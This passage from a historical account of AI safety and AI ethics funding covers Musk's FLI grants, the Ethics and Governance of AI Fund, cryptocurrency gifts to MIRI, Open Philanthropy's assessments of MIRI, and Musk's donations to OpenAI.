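Tegmark credits the 2015 conference and the grants with helping to bring AI safety into the mainstream. Some evidence supports this. About 300 teams applied in the first round, many from fields that had never dealt with the subject, and writing a proposal made them think about it. Open Philanthropy believed that the round made AI safety research look more legitimate and opened up new lines of work. It singled out a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt organised at a leading machine learning conference in 2016, with support from its grant. Open Philanthropy was not a neutral judge, because Steinhardt was also one of its technical advisers.

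The grant programme may also have influenced government funders. An NSF programme director contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and Russell pressed for wording similar to FLI's in an NSF call for proposals. Influence on a large public funder could matter more than any single grant, but FLI had published the letter before Musk announced his gift, and Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grants had played any part. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the publicity around the grants and a DARPA programme on AI systems that can explain their decisions, but had no specific evidence.

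Several of the people who stayed in the field were already committed to it. Russell had helped write FLI's research priorities before the grants began. Bostrom and MIRI's researchers had worked on AI risk for years, and Christiano had been writing about it before he received a grant. They didn't enter the field because of the money, but it probably let them do more work, and sooner.

The later work of mainstream computer scientists is a better test, but there is little record of it. According to the 2017 workshop programme, established researchers such as Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon and Percy Liang of Stanford were presenting work from the round 18 months after the awards. They were still receiving the money, so their attendance is weak evidence of what they did when it ran out. Of the 37 lead researchers from 2015, only Evans and Ermon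 led a project in 2018, but the second round was small and narrower, and others may have found money elsewhere. No one appears to have published a count of how many kept working on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy published the most detailed assessment so far in April 2017. It judged nine of the 37 projects to be both promising and unlikely to have happened without the round. Dewey, who made many of these judgements, had helped run the competition, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Both facts might have made the review generous, so its doubts about the other projects carry more weight. The review also came halfway through a three-year programme, too early to judge the grants' effect on careers. The later *2018 AI Safety Literature Review* covers MIRI, AI Impacts and the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, but it is a guide for donors choosing between organisations and does not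 trace results to particular grants.

Much of what followed would probably have happened without Musk, only later. Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority by March 2015 and had money to spend, and rapid progress in AI was drawing attention to safety anyway. Academic interest is now far greater, but too much has happened since 2015 to credit that growth to Musk's gift. A recent alignment research funding programme run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has £27 million available and attracted more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

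Musk's money may have had its largest effect on Open Philanthropy, the next funder. Through the grant round, Open Philanthropy got an early look at who wanted to work on AI safety and came into close contact with Dewey, whom it later hired. It also thought that reviewing proposals might have deepened Dario Amodei's engagement with AI safety, though it was not confident of this. Amodei was working at OpenAI by the time of the Asilomar conference.

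Comparing the later publications and jobs of the 2015 winners and losing finalists would give a fairer estimate of what the grants changed, because the two groups had similar interests and had put in similar effort. Outsiders can't easily do this because the rejected proposals are confidential. FLI and Open Philanthropy have the losing finalists' names, but neither has published such a comparison.

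## The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, 2017 onwards

In January 2017, the month of the Asilomar conference, a different group of donors announced the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. The fund dealt with software that already influenced which news people saw, which loans they could get and how courts treated them, and the announcement did not mention superintelligence. The donors wanted lawyers, social scientists, philosophers and faith leaders to help shape this software alongside engineers and companies.

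In Omidyar Network's launch announcement, *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito asked how to stop machines from repeating and amplifying human biases. Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain worried about software that makes big decisions nobody can understand or answer for. Neither problem depends on AI becoming more capable than people. Even a crude statistical formula can treat people unfairly if a bank or a court relies on it.

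LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each committed $10 million, together nearly three quarters of the money. The Knight Foundation, which mainly supports journalism and local communities, committed $5 million. The Hewlett Foundation and James Pallotta, an investor who founded the Raptor Group, committed $1 million each. The $27 million total was almost three times Musk's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Johnson (2017) pointed out in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* that Hoffman had also helped Musk and Thiel launch OpenAI.

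These were pledges, and some of the money came later. The Hewlett Foundation's grant record, *The Miami Foundation* (2017), dates the foundation's $1 million grant to 7 August 2017, four weeks after the fund announced its first awards.

### Why Harvard and MIT were the anchors

The donors chose two "anchor institutions" to carry out much of the work: the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which Zittrain had co-founded. According to Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, the two main reasons were that universities could bring together people whom an industry-led project might not reach, and that both centres had experience of turning interdisciplinary ideas into working projects. Berkman Klein had helped start Creative Commons, which provides free copyright licences. The two centres already ran a joint programme called Assembly, in which technology professionals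 spent several months working on a public problem.

The Miami Foundation, a local charity that manages money for other organisations, administered the fund. Hoffman, Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation were to form a governing board with the two anchor institutions and distribute the awards. The two largest recipients therefore helped decide where the money went. Ito also sat on the Knight Foundation's board until 2019.

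In October 2017 the fund set up a steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote. The committee hired Tim Hwang, who had worked on AI policy at Google, as director. By then the fund had announced more than a quarter of the $27 million.

### The first $7.6 million

The fund made its first awards on 10 July 2017. According to Omidyar Network (2017), the anchors received $5.9 million for work on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, and seven other groups shared $1.7 million. The table shows what the seven set out to do and how much they had received in total by 2022. The totals come from the main review of the fund, *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022).

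| Recipient | Task announced in 2017 | Total by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | Study bias and data collection as essential services adopt AI | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Brazil | Study AI in Latin America and co-host a symposium on inclusion | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | Bring lawyers and engineers together on making AI's decisions interpretable | $252,291 |
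| Access Now, Brussels | Write guidance on the EU's new data protection law | $200,000 |
| Data & Society, New York | Study the human work hidden inside AI systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML | Hold a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Run workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |

The totals add up to about $1.86 million, so at least one group received more money later. John Bracken of the Knight Foundation told TechCrunch that results from each grant were due within twelve months, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*. Musk's grants had allowed academics up to three years.

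### Risk scores in criminal justice

Many American courts use statistical tools to help decide who should wait for trial in jail. These tools compare facts about a defendant, such as age and past arrests, with the records of earlier defendants, and produce a score for how likely the person is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. If police have made arrests more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, the records will reflect that, and the tools may rate people from those neighbourhoods as riskier even if they behave no differently.

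Berkman Klein's lawyers and a Media Lab team worked on these tools together. Nobody had a good overview of which courts used which tools or how well they worked, so the lawyers started a public database. The two teams also criticised the tools in an open letter and a research paper, and urged the Massachusetts legislature to investigate their advantages and drawbacks before adopting them. Legislators changed the bill in line with that advice, according to the anchors' reports and an interview with Ito. Others were also lobbying on the bill, so it is hard to know how much the letter mattered.

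*Interventions over Predictions* (2018), which Ito and Zittrain wrote with three colleagues, argued that the debate had focused too much on whether the scores were accurate or biased, and too little on their purpose. Suppose a score correctly predicts that someone will miss a hearing. A judge could jail the person, but the court could also send a reminder or pay for a bus ticket, and a better prediction does not settle which response is right.

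The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that received $235,000, instead worked through the courts, supporting defendants who wanted to examine the DNA analysis software that had linked them to crimes. In a Pennsylvania case, the court ordered the software's developer to show its code to the defence, ruling that the company's interest in secrecy did not outweigh the defendant's rights. This is one of the fund's better-documented results, because the ruling is public and other defendants can cite it.

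### Autonomous vehicles and dataset labels

The best-known project on autonomous vehicles was the Media Lab's Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a car about to crash should save, such as its passengers or a group of pedestrians. The researchers compared many answers to estimate which features of the victims mattered to people. The site had collected 2.5 million responses by the time the fund was getting started, so the fund paid for later work on a project that was already successful. The results appeared in *Nature* in 2018, and a member of Germany's commission on autonomous vehicles called the research important to its ethical guidelines.

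Surveys can measure what people prefer, but those preferences may be unjust, and real cars seldom face choices as clear as the ones in a survey. Two philosophers on the fund's own list of publications, John Basl and Jeff Behrends, wrote an article titled *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*.

The Data Nutrition Project came out of Assembly in 2018 and later received $230,000. Its founders designed a standard label, modelled on American food nutrition labels, that tells developers what a dataset contains and lacks. With a New York cancer hospital, they examined the major collections of skin images used in dermatology. None of the collections they assessed was representative of people's skin colours. A program trained on such images might recognise a disease well on light skin but miss it on dark skin. A developer who read the label would know to check for this.

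### Later awards and the open call

Hwang and the anchors found most later recipients through people they knew. They wanted to decide quickly and without a formal process, which Etulain and colleagues describe as a "Silicon Valley mindset". The largest of these grants were $750,000 in start-up money for The Markup, which investigates how powerful institutions use technology, and $700,000 for a Harvard centre studying media manipulation.

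One grant overlapped with the work Musk had funded. Allan Dafoe's Centre for the Governance of AI received $250,000, partly for research on what AI experts expected to happen. This was about 1 percent of the fund's total giving.

The donors had not planned an open call at first, but they changed their minds because the same applicants kept coming back (Mulcahey, *Initiative selects winners that use AI to combat media challenges*, 2019). In September 2018 the fund offered $750,000 for projects on AI and the news. According to the University of Utah, 520 applied, and about half of the applications came from outside the United States, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Meet the 66 finalists in the AI and the News Open Challenge* (2018). Seven won in March 2019, including Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, and Tattle, an Indian group that built tools for tracking misinformation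 on WhatsApp. Tattle's founders left their jobs to work on it when they received the grant.

| Route | Awards | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants to the two anchors | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| Open call | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |
| Total | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% |

### Ito's resignation

In September 2019 Ito resigned as director of the Media Lab after journalists revealed his financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with sex trafficking girls who had donated to the lab. Ito also gave up a visiting professorship at Harvard Law School and his seat on the Knight Foundation's board, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). He had held positions at both anchor universities and at one of the fund's donors. None of the fund's published donor lists includes Epstein.

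The Media Lab may have lost a third year of funding because of the scandal. The fund gave Berkman Klein grants for 2017, 2018 and 2019 but gave the Media Lab grants only for 2017 and 2018. Berkman Klein signed its first grant agreement in September 2017 and submitted its final report on the second year in September 2019, so its third grant probably began about the time Ito resigned. The donors could also have decided earlier, for unrelated reasons. Etulain and colleagues interviewed Ito in 2022, but their evaluation does not explain the difference.

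### How the fund ended

The fund made nearly all its awards by the end of 2019, and its last project finished in 2022. The Miami Foundation hired Caribou Digital, a consultancy, to evaluate it in August 2021, when the money was running out. Etulain and colleagues treat the wind-down as the planned end of a five-year effort.

The fund awarded $23.3 million, or 86 percent of the $27 million announced. Part of the gap comes from the pledges, as the evaluators count only $26 million raised. They do not mention Pallotta, and neither does the list of funders on a later application page by the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, as the fund came to be known, so his $1 million may never have arrived. That leaves about $2.7 million, some of which presumably paid for the director, the administration and the evaluation.

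### What the fund achieved

The grantees produced more than 250 publications. In the evaluators' random sample of 45 academic works, a third had at least 100 citations and almost a third had five or fewer. Ten of the 39 grantees linked their work to a specific change in policy or business practice. Seven, which had received about $1.4 million in total, reported no effect beyond the papers or prototypes they had made.

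Most of this evidence comes from the grantees. They gave 25 of the 30 interviews, and only eight of the 37 who received a survey answered it. Many of them had little way of knowing whether they had influenced a technology company, because companies rarely tell researchers when they change something in response. Some who did know had signed confidentiality agreements. The effect on companies could therefore be larger or smaller than the evaluation suggests.

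Amazon is an exception. It publicly credited a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000, with shaping the bias tests it offers customers who build AI systems.

The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts (ACLU) also has a strong case for its impact. It used part of its $500,000 to hire a lawyer for a campaign against government use of facial recognition. The evaluators say the campaign contributed to eight local bans, while the ACLU counted seven. Berkman Klein's claim to have guided the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted, is harder to assess because many other experts advised the same group.

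The grant to FAT ML, less than 1 percent of the fund's awards, may have had the most lasting effect for its cost. It helped the organisers turn a small workshop attached to larger machine learning conferences into a separate yearly conference, now called ACM FAccT. One organiser said that it had helped make the ethics of AI a legitimate subject in technical fields that had not taken it seriously.

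The anchors did less well at building a community. They had promised a "common roof" for people working on AI ethics, but the fund made no official effort to bring its grantees together, and the two centres stopped working together.

### Criticism of the fund

Inside Philanthropy's *Don't let the robots rule* (2017) remarked that the main grantees would surprise nobody, and the awards were indeed concentrated. The anchor institutions received 62 percent, and about $1.3 million for five other Harvard programmes brought the combined share of Harvard and the Media Lab to 68 percent. Academic institutions as a whole received 80 percent, and the evaluators counted only six of the 39 grantees as based outside the United States. They thought the fund should have done more, and suggested that similar funds limit how many grants one type of organisation can receive.

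Urs Gasser, Berkman Klein's executive director, had answered this concern when the fund announced its first awards, saying that Harvard and MIT were only one part of a global conversation and that the smaller grants would bring in other voices. The open call did bring in other voices, but it accounted for 3 percent of the money.

Relying on personal networks also created awkward overlaps. The evaluation lists Hwang and the University of Texas at Austin as recipients of money for COGSEC, a 2021 online conference on investigating disinformation. It lists $400,000 for each, but subtracting the other network grants leaves only about $460,000 for both. Hwang was no longer director by the time of the evaluation, but it is unclear whether he had left when the fund made the award.

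Rodrigo Ochigame, a former Media Lab researcher, made a broader criticism in The Intercept in December 2019. He called Silicon Valley's promotion of ethical AI "a strategic lobbying effort" that used universities to gain respectability. In his view, companies wanted to avoid strict laws such as the bans on facial recognition that several cities had passed that year. Microsoft had lobbied instead for milder rules, such as tests for bias, that a large company can easily afford to follow. Research on making such systems fairer could help companies by distracting from whether anyone should use them at all.

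Ochigame pointed to Hwang's previous job at Google and Ito's regular meetings with technology executives. Hoffman's ties to the industry were at least as close. Microsoft had bought LinkedIn for $26 billion a month before the fund's launch, according to GeekWire, and Hoffman had joined Microsoft's board by the time of the first awards.

The fund's leaders saw it as a counterweight to industry, and some of its grants are hard to explain as lobbying for technology companies. The ACLU used the fund's money to campaign in Massachusetts for strict bans like the one in Somerville, which Ochigame cited as an example. A Microsoft director was therefore helping to pay for a campaign for stricter rules than Microsoft wanted. Other grants went to The Markup, which investigated technology companies, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which opposed a software maker in court.

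Ochigame's argument is stronger against the anchor institutions, which made access to companies part of how they worked. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI at Berkman Klein* (2019) describes closed-door meetings where companies discussed their problems with AI, and a visit to Facebook to see how it moderated content. Executives may speak more frankly in private, but outsiders can't tell whether the researchers changed the companies' behaviour or softened their own criticism to keep access.

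### Hoffman's views on risk and regulation

At the fund's launch in 2017, Hoffman spoke of an "urgency to ensure that AI benefits society and minimizes harm", but did not call for any particular law. He thought the data and code behind decisions could be largely invisible in areas such as education, transport, health care, criminal justice and the economy.

Hoffman later became one of the best-known optimists about AI. In *Superagency* (2025), written with Greg Beato, he divides opinion into four groups. "Doomers" fear that AI will destroy humanity, "Gloomers" concentrate on nearer harms such as lost jobs and bias, and "Zoomers" want to build quickly with few restrictions. Hoffman calls himself a "Bloomer", someone who expects large benefits but thinks developers should take care. He argues that companies should release AI widely in small steps and correct problems as users find them. He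 accepts some regulation but opposes rules that would make developers prove a system safe before anyone can use it.

Many of the people Hoffman funded to study AI in 2017 would probably count as Gloomers. The ACLU's campaign for bans also conflicts with his preference for releasing technology first and correcting it afterwards. His large investments in AI companies give him a financial reason to favour quick release, but he was already investing in technology companies when he gave $10 million to a fund that supported some of their critics.

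## Cryptocurrency donors and the arrival of Open Philanthropy, 2013 to 2020

While Hoffman and his partners were paying for work on courts and news feeds, cryptocurrency prices rose sharply, and some of the people who profited gave to charities concerned with the risks of superintelligence. MIRI is the best-documented case because it published breakdowns of its income. Cryptocurrency made up about 42 percent of what it raised in 2017. In 2018 the share was 23 percent, and Open Philanthropy gave MIRI more than all the cryptocurrency donors combined.

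### Why cryptocurrency owners gave to AI risk

Many of these donors probably knew MIRI's arguments before they had money to give. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) describes a survey of nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013. Of about 35 people who replied, 21 had first found MIRI through Yudkowsky's posts on LessWrong or on Overcoming Bias, where he had blogged earlier. The survey did not cover cryptocurrency, but if most of MIRI's larger donors came from one online community, MIRI stood to gain whenever members of that community became rich.

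A small contest in November 2018 is more direct evidence. WeTrust, a cryptocurrency project, offered to match donations of ether, Ethereum's currency, to 18 charities. Its formula, based on a model Buterin had helped devise, rewarded charities for their number of donors as well as the amount they raised. According to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019), MIRI received 64 qualifying donations worth about 148 ether, while the runner-up, the Lupus Foundation, received 22 worth about 24. MIRI won over 91 percent of the matching money. It probably helped that some of its supporters had tried to work out how the formula treated gifts of different sizes. The whole campaign raised only about $31,000.

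Tax law gave American cryptocurrency owners a reason to donate their coins rather than sell them and donate the cash. The US treats cryptocurrency as property, so anyone who sells it at a profit owes tax on the gain. Donors who give a charity coins they have owned for more than a year pay no tax on the gain and can usually deduct the coins' full market value from their taxable income, up to a yearly limit.

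Suppose an investor bought ether for $1,000 and it was worth $100,000 in December 2017. She paid the top federal tax rates that year, 20 percent on long-term gains and 39.6 percent on other income.

| | Sell the ether, then give the cash | Give the ether |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on the gain of $99,000 | $19,800 | $0 |
| Charity receives | $80,200 | $100,000 |
| Income tax saved by the deduction | $31,759 | $39,600 |

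If she gives the ether directly, the charity gets $19,800 more and she is about $7,800 better off. The advantage grows with the gain, and early buyers had enormous gains by the end of 2017.

Tax savings don't explain why the money went to AI risk, because the same rules apply to a gift to a food bank. They probably don't explain the largest cryptocurrency gift of 2017 either, since MIRI counted it as international and the donor may not have owed US tax.

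### Jed McCaleb's XRP

Jed McCaleb had founded the bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and created Ripple, a payment network with its own currency, XRP. Around the start of 2014 he gave MIRI XRP worth about $525,000. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported that this was the largest single contribution in MIRI's history. In the same fundraising year, from March 2013 to February 2014, Thiel gave $250,000 and Tallinn gave $100,000.

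The dollar figure is only the value on the day of the gift. MIRI now held more XRP than it wanted, and in January 2014 it offered to sell some to its supporters. By late March it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for about $227,000. At that price the whole gift would have been worth about $900,000, but MIRI still had to sell the rest at whatever price it could get. It expected the gift and a successful fundraiser to pay for the beginnings of a full-time research team.

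### The boom of 2017

On 30 May 2017 an anonymous Ethereum investor gave MIRI $1.01 million, equal to 44 percent of everything MIRI had raised in 2016. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) calls the gift a surprise. That summer MIRI announced four new full-time researchers, but the gift was probably not the reason for hiring them. Two months before the money arrived, MIRI had already written in *2016 in review* (2017) that it expected to grow from seven research fellows to ten within a few months.

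MIRI's December fundraiser had three targets, the highest of them $1.25 million. It raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, about 66 percent of it in cryptocurrency. Buterin gave $763,970 in ether near the end of the month. (MIRI's annual review gives $764,970, so one of the figures is probably a typing error.) Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin. Buterin, Calderon, Marius van Voorden and a group of poker players supplied about nine tenths of the cryptocurrency. Donations not made in cryptocurrency came to about $850,000, which was MIRI's second target.

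The poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, promised to match donations to MIRI and nine other charities, dollar for dollar, until the end of December. The challenge began at $1 million and grew to $2 million. Donors claimed the match by sending in the receipt for their gift. Raising for Effective Giving, a charity that works with professional poker players, ran the scheme. MIRI's share had a limit of $300,000, which its donors reached within two weeks. The players paid MIRI in bitcoin.

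The players had already chosen ten charities, including GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. If they meant to give away the full $2 million anyway, donations to MIRI mainly moved the players' money to it from the other nine. A donor who thought MIRI was the best of the ten would still have had good reason to take part.

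### What MIRI did with the money

The money mainly let MIRI grow faster in a direction it had already chosen. During 2017 it was moving from pure mathematics towards projects involving programming and experiments, and it found engineers easier to hire than the few theorists who suited its older work. It had planned to grow slowly to 13–17 research staff. In its December appeal, MIRI (2017) announced that it would hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected to spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

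MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, more than it had planned to spend in 2019. According to its *2018 in review* (2019), the largest share of the extra money went to recruiting. MIRI ran eight workshops to introduce programmers to AI risk and spent about $170,000 on nine research interns. It also spent about $300,000 securing and renovating a larger office, which it started paying for before it could move in, and raised the salaries of some staff who had been earning well below the market rate.

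By December 2019 MIRI had nearly met its hiring plan. It had added eight research staff, and a ninth was due to start in February, for a total of 20. But in the MIRI (2019) fundraising appeal, executive director Nate Soares reported that research progress had been slower than expected. He was disappointed by how long he had spent clearing up his own confusion, though he still expected exciting results reasonably soon. Outsiders could not check his account because MIRI had decided to keep most of its new research private.

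### When prices fell

MIRI had seen the danger of relying on cryptocurrency. It left large surprise gifts out of its 2017 forecasts, calling it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls", and raised its reserve target from one year's spending to a year and a half's. Because its finances were much stronger than before, it also suggested that long-standing supporters might consider other projects that year.

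In 2018 MIRI raised just over $5.1 million, 12 percent less than in 2017. Cryptocurrency donations fell by $1.2 million, more than the overall decline. A second anonymous Ethereum investor, who lived in Canada, gave $1.02 million through a fund that offered Canadians tax relief. If MIRI counted this gift as cryptocurrency, its other cryptocurrency donors gave only about $150,000 in total.

The winter fundraisers show the fall more clearly.

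| Fundraiser | Total | Donors | Share in cryptocurrency | Other money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | 66% | About $850,000 |
| November–December 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | About 6% | About $895,000 |
| December 2019 | $601,120 | More than 259 | Not reported | Not reported |

Excluding cryptocurrency donations, MIRI's 2018 fundraiser raised slightly more than the previous one, with almost as many donors. So MIRI's ordinary supporters had not lost interest, but cryptocurrency holders had less to give, or less reason to give it then.

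The 2019 fundraiser fell well short of its $1 million goal. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that some donors were waiting for a better ether price before giving again. Others objected to MIRI's secrecy or felt unable to judge research they could not read. Changes to US tax deductions and a lack of matching offers may also have reduced donations, and MIRI did not know which reason mattered most. Waiting for prices to recover makes sense for one donor, but if many wait at once, the charity loses income for months or years while its salaries stay the same. By then MIRI was spending about $6 million a year, nearly three times as much as in 2017.

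### Open Philanthropy's doubts about MIRI

MIRI could afford this largely because of Open Philanthropy, which was at first a reluctant donor. In 2016 it gave $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. MIRI's autumn fundraiser had missed its target, and the grant raised MIRI's income for the year so far from $1.23 million to $1.73 million.

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research far more closely than most donors could. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, divided up the four results that MIRI had written down, and seven professors and a graduate student also reviewed them. Daniel Dewey, who had joined Open Philanthropy by then, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and why it might matter.

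Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research Open Philanthropy could support. The advisers thought the five results together were about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was their most important criticism, given how AI has developed since.

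MIRI had predicted that even if it had made real progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. If that was right, a poor review was weak evidence against the research, but donors also had little basis for judging the work except trust in MIRI's staff.

Open Philanthropy decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It still made a grant because it was unsure of its judgement. Few people were qualified to assess the work, and Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right goals, which dated back to 2001, and it intended part of the grant to compensate MIRI's staff for their time on the review.

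### How one review changed the next grant

In October 2017, between the two big Ethereum gifts, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as in 2016. The main reason was a new review of logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Logical induction was the fifth result from 2016, which had received no outside review at the time because MIRI had not yet written it up.

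The new reviewer, a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, was very positive. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains that the organisation was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing its advisers' views, but now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

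One favourable review is a weak reason for such an increase, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it would not normally make a comparable grant on that basis alone. The decision makes more sense as a bet, since a wealthy funder can reasonably pay for research that will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough and few others are trying the same thing.

Open Philanthropy explained its later grants much more briefly. It gave $2,652,500 over two years in 2019 and $7,703,750 over two years in 2020. For both, it wrote that it saw the arguments for and against much as before, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The 2020 grant was about 15 times the size of the first, but most of the published reasoning behind it dates from 2016 and 2017.

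### A cryptocurrency partnership that failed

There seems to be no published record of any other AI risk organisation receiving a cryptocurrency gift on the scale of MIRI's before 2021. The closest was a plan for Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, to help pay for Open Philanthropy's grants (Karnofsky 2019, *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*). MIRI would have benefited from this too, as its 2020 grant was meant to include $1.46 million from Delo.

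Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership after Delo faced legal charges, and never received any money from him. Moskovitz and Tuna paid his share, so MIRI still got the full amount. It might not have if Delo had promised the money to MIRI directly.

### When Open Philanthropy overtook the other donors

The table compares MIRI's main sources of income. It leaves out donated goods and services.

| Period | Total raised | Cryptocurrency | Open Philanthropy | Others |
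|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 to February 2014 | $1.57 million | 33%, from McCaleb alone | None | 67%, including 16% from Thiel |
| 2016 | $2.29 million | Not reported | 22% | 78%, including any cryptocurrency |
| 2017 | $5.85 million | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| 2018 | $5.1 million | 23% | 27% | 50% |

When Open Philanthropy became MIRI's dominant funder depends on the measure. Its grant was the largest contribution MIRI reported for 2016. By October 2017 it had paid MIRI $1.75 million, more than the Thiel Foundation's lifetime total of $1,627,000. It overtook the cryptocurrency donors as a group in 2018. MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy's grants would cover about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, whereas Thiel had probably provided less than 40 percent of MIRI's income even in 2010.

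These dates apply only to MIRI. Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million to FLI's 2015 grant round and later funded Stuart Russell's new research centre at Berkeley, so it was important to the wider field before it dominated MIRI's budget. Nobody appears to have published Open Philanthropy's share of all AI safety funding for each of these years.

Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI ran for two or three years and did not shrink when the price of ether fell, which made it easier for MIRI to promise people salaries. But more than half of MIRI's budget now depended on a single funder that had repeatedly said it was unconvinced by MIRI's research.

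Cryptocurrency donors gave far more in 2021. MIRI sold one anonymous donor's tokens for $15.6 million, and FLI raised roughly $500 million from Shiba Inu coins that Buterin had expected to fetch $25 million at most (MEXC, *Vitalik Buterin explains $500M SHIB donation, distances himself from AI safety lobbying*, 2026). In March 2026 Buterin criticised FLI's turn towards political campaigning for AI regulation, warning that large, well-funded campaigns could easily backfire. He said he preferred to support open-source technology for security and pandemic detection.

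## Elon Musk after 2015: OpenAI, the lawsuit and xAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, a laboratory to build AGI, in December 2015, five months after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose who would receive his grant money. His co-founders included Sam Altman, the software engineer Greg Brockman and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million over the next five years, nearly four times his 2015 gift to FLI.

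### A charity to rival Google

The founders set up OpenAI as a charity because they had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounted this in a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against the company (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Most of the facts in the ruling were undisputed. The founders agreed that safety should be a "first-class requirement", that a foundation should own the technology, and that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain. It would try to make its work open source, so that anyone could use and modify it. Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

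The plan followed from Musk's failure to stop Google from buying DeepMind. If one company reached AGI first, its owners might gain enormous power. A charity has no shareholders pressing for profits, and if it shared its results, nobody could keep the technology to themselves.

This mainly addressed who would control AGI. It did less to reduce the danger that had worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a machine whose goals nobody could control, because such a machine would be as dangerous if a charity built it as if Google did. Sharing the work might even increase that danger by giving careless developers the same tools as careful ones.

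In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk and OpenAI's other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He argued that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share its science. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI published this exchange in a blog post in March 2024, soon after Musk first sued. The company chose which emails to release, but Musk's reply weakens his later complaint that secrecy betrayed the founding idea.

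### The $1 billion and what arrived

OpenAI announced at its launch that its backers had committed $1 billion. It named Musk, Altman, Brockman, Thiel, Hoffman and the investor Jessica Livingston, along with three organisations, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. In another email from the 2024 post, Musk had urged his partners to announce $1 billion because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever the others did not provide.

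He did not do so. According to OpenAI, the charity raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so about 13 percent of the $1 billion was donated. Thiel and Hoffman were listed as backers, but that is weak evidence of how much either man gave.

The reported total of Musk's donations to OpenAI has shrunk over time. In March 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated about $100 million. *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (Eslinger, 2026) gives $45 million. The judge's figure of about $38 million is the best available, because she drew it from payment records and treated it as undisputed.

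According to her ruling, Musk gave $5 million a quarter "from 2016 to 2017" and spent $12.7 million on OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Eight payments of $5 million would come to $40 million, more than he gave in total. Subtracting the rent from his total leaves about $25 million, so he probably made only five quarterly payments.

This breakdown also explains why accounts give different dates for his last donation. OpenAI's lawyers said that his direct donations stopped in 2017, when the quarterly payments ended. Musk kept paying the rent until his last payment on 14 September 2020. After his break with the other founders and his departure from the board in February 2018, he contributed just under $10 million, about a quarter of his total support.

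Most of the money reached OpenAI indirectly. Musk first gave through YC.org, a charity that received donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. He then used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. Such a fund legally owns the money once the donor has paid it in, which became important in court.

### The quarrel over control

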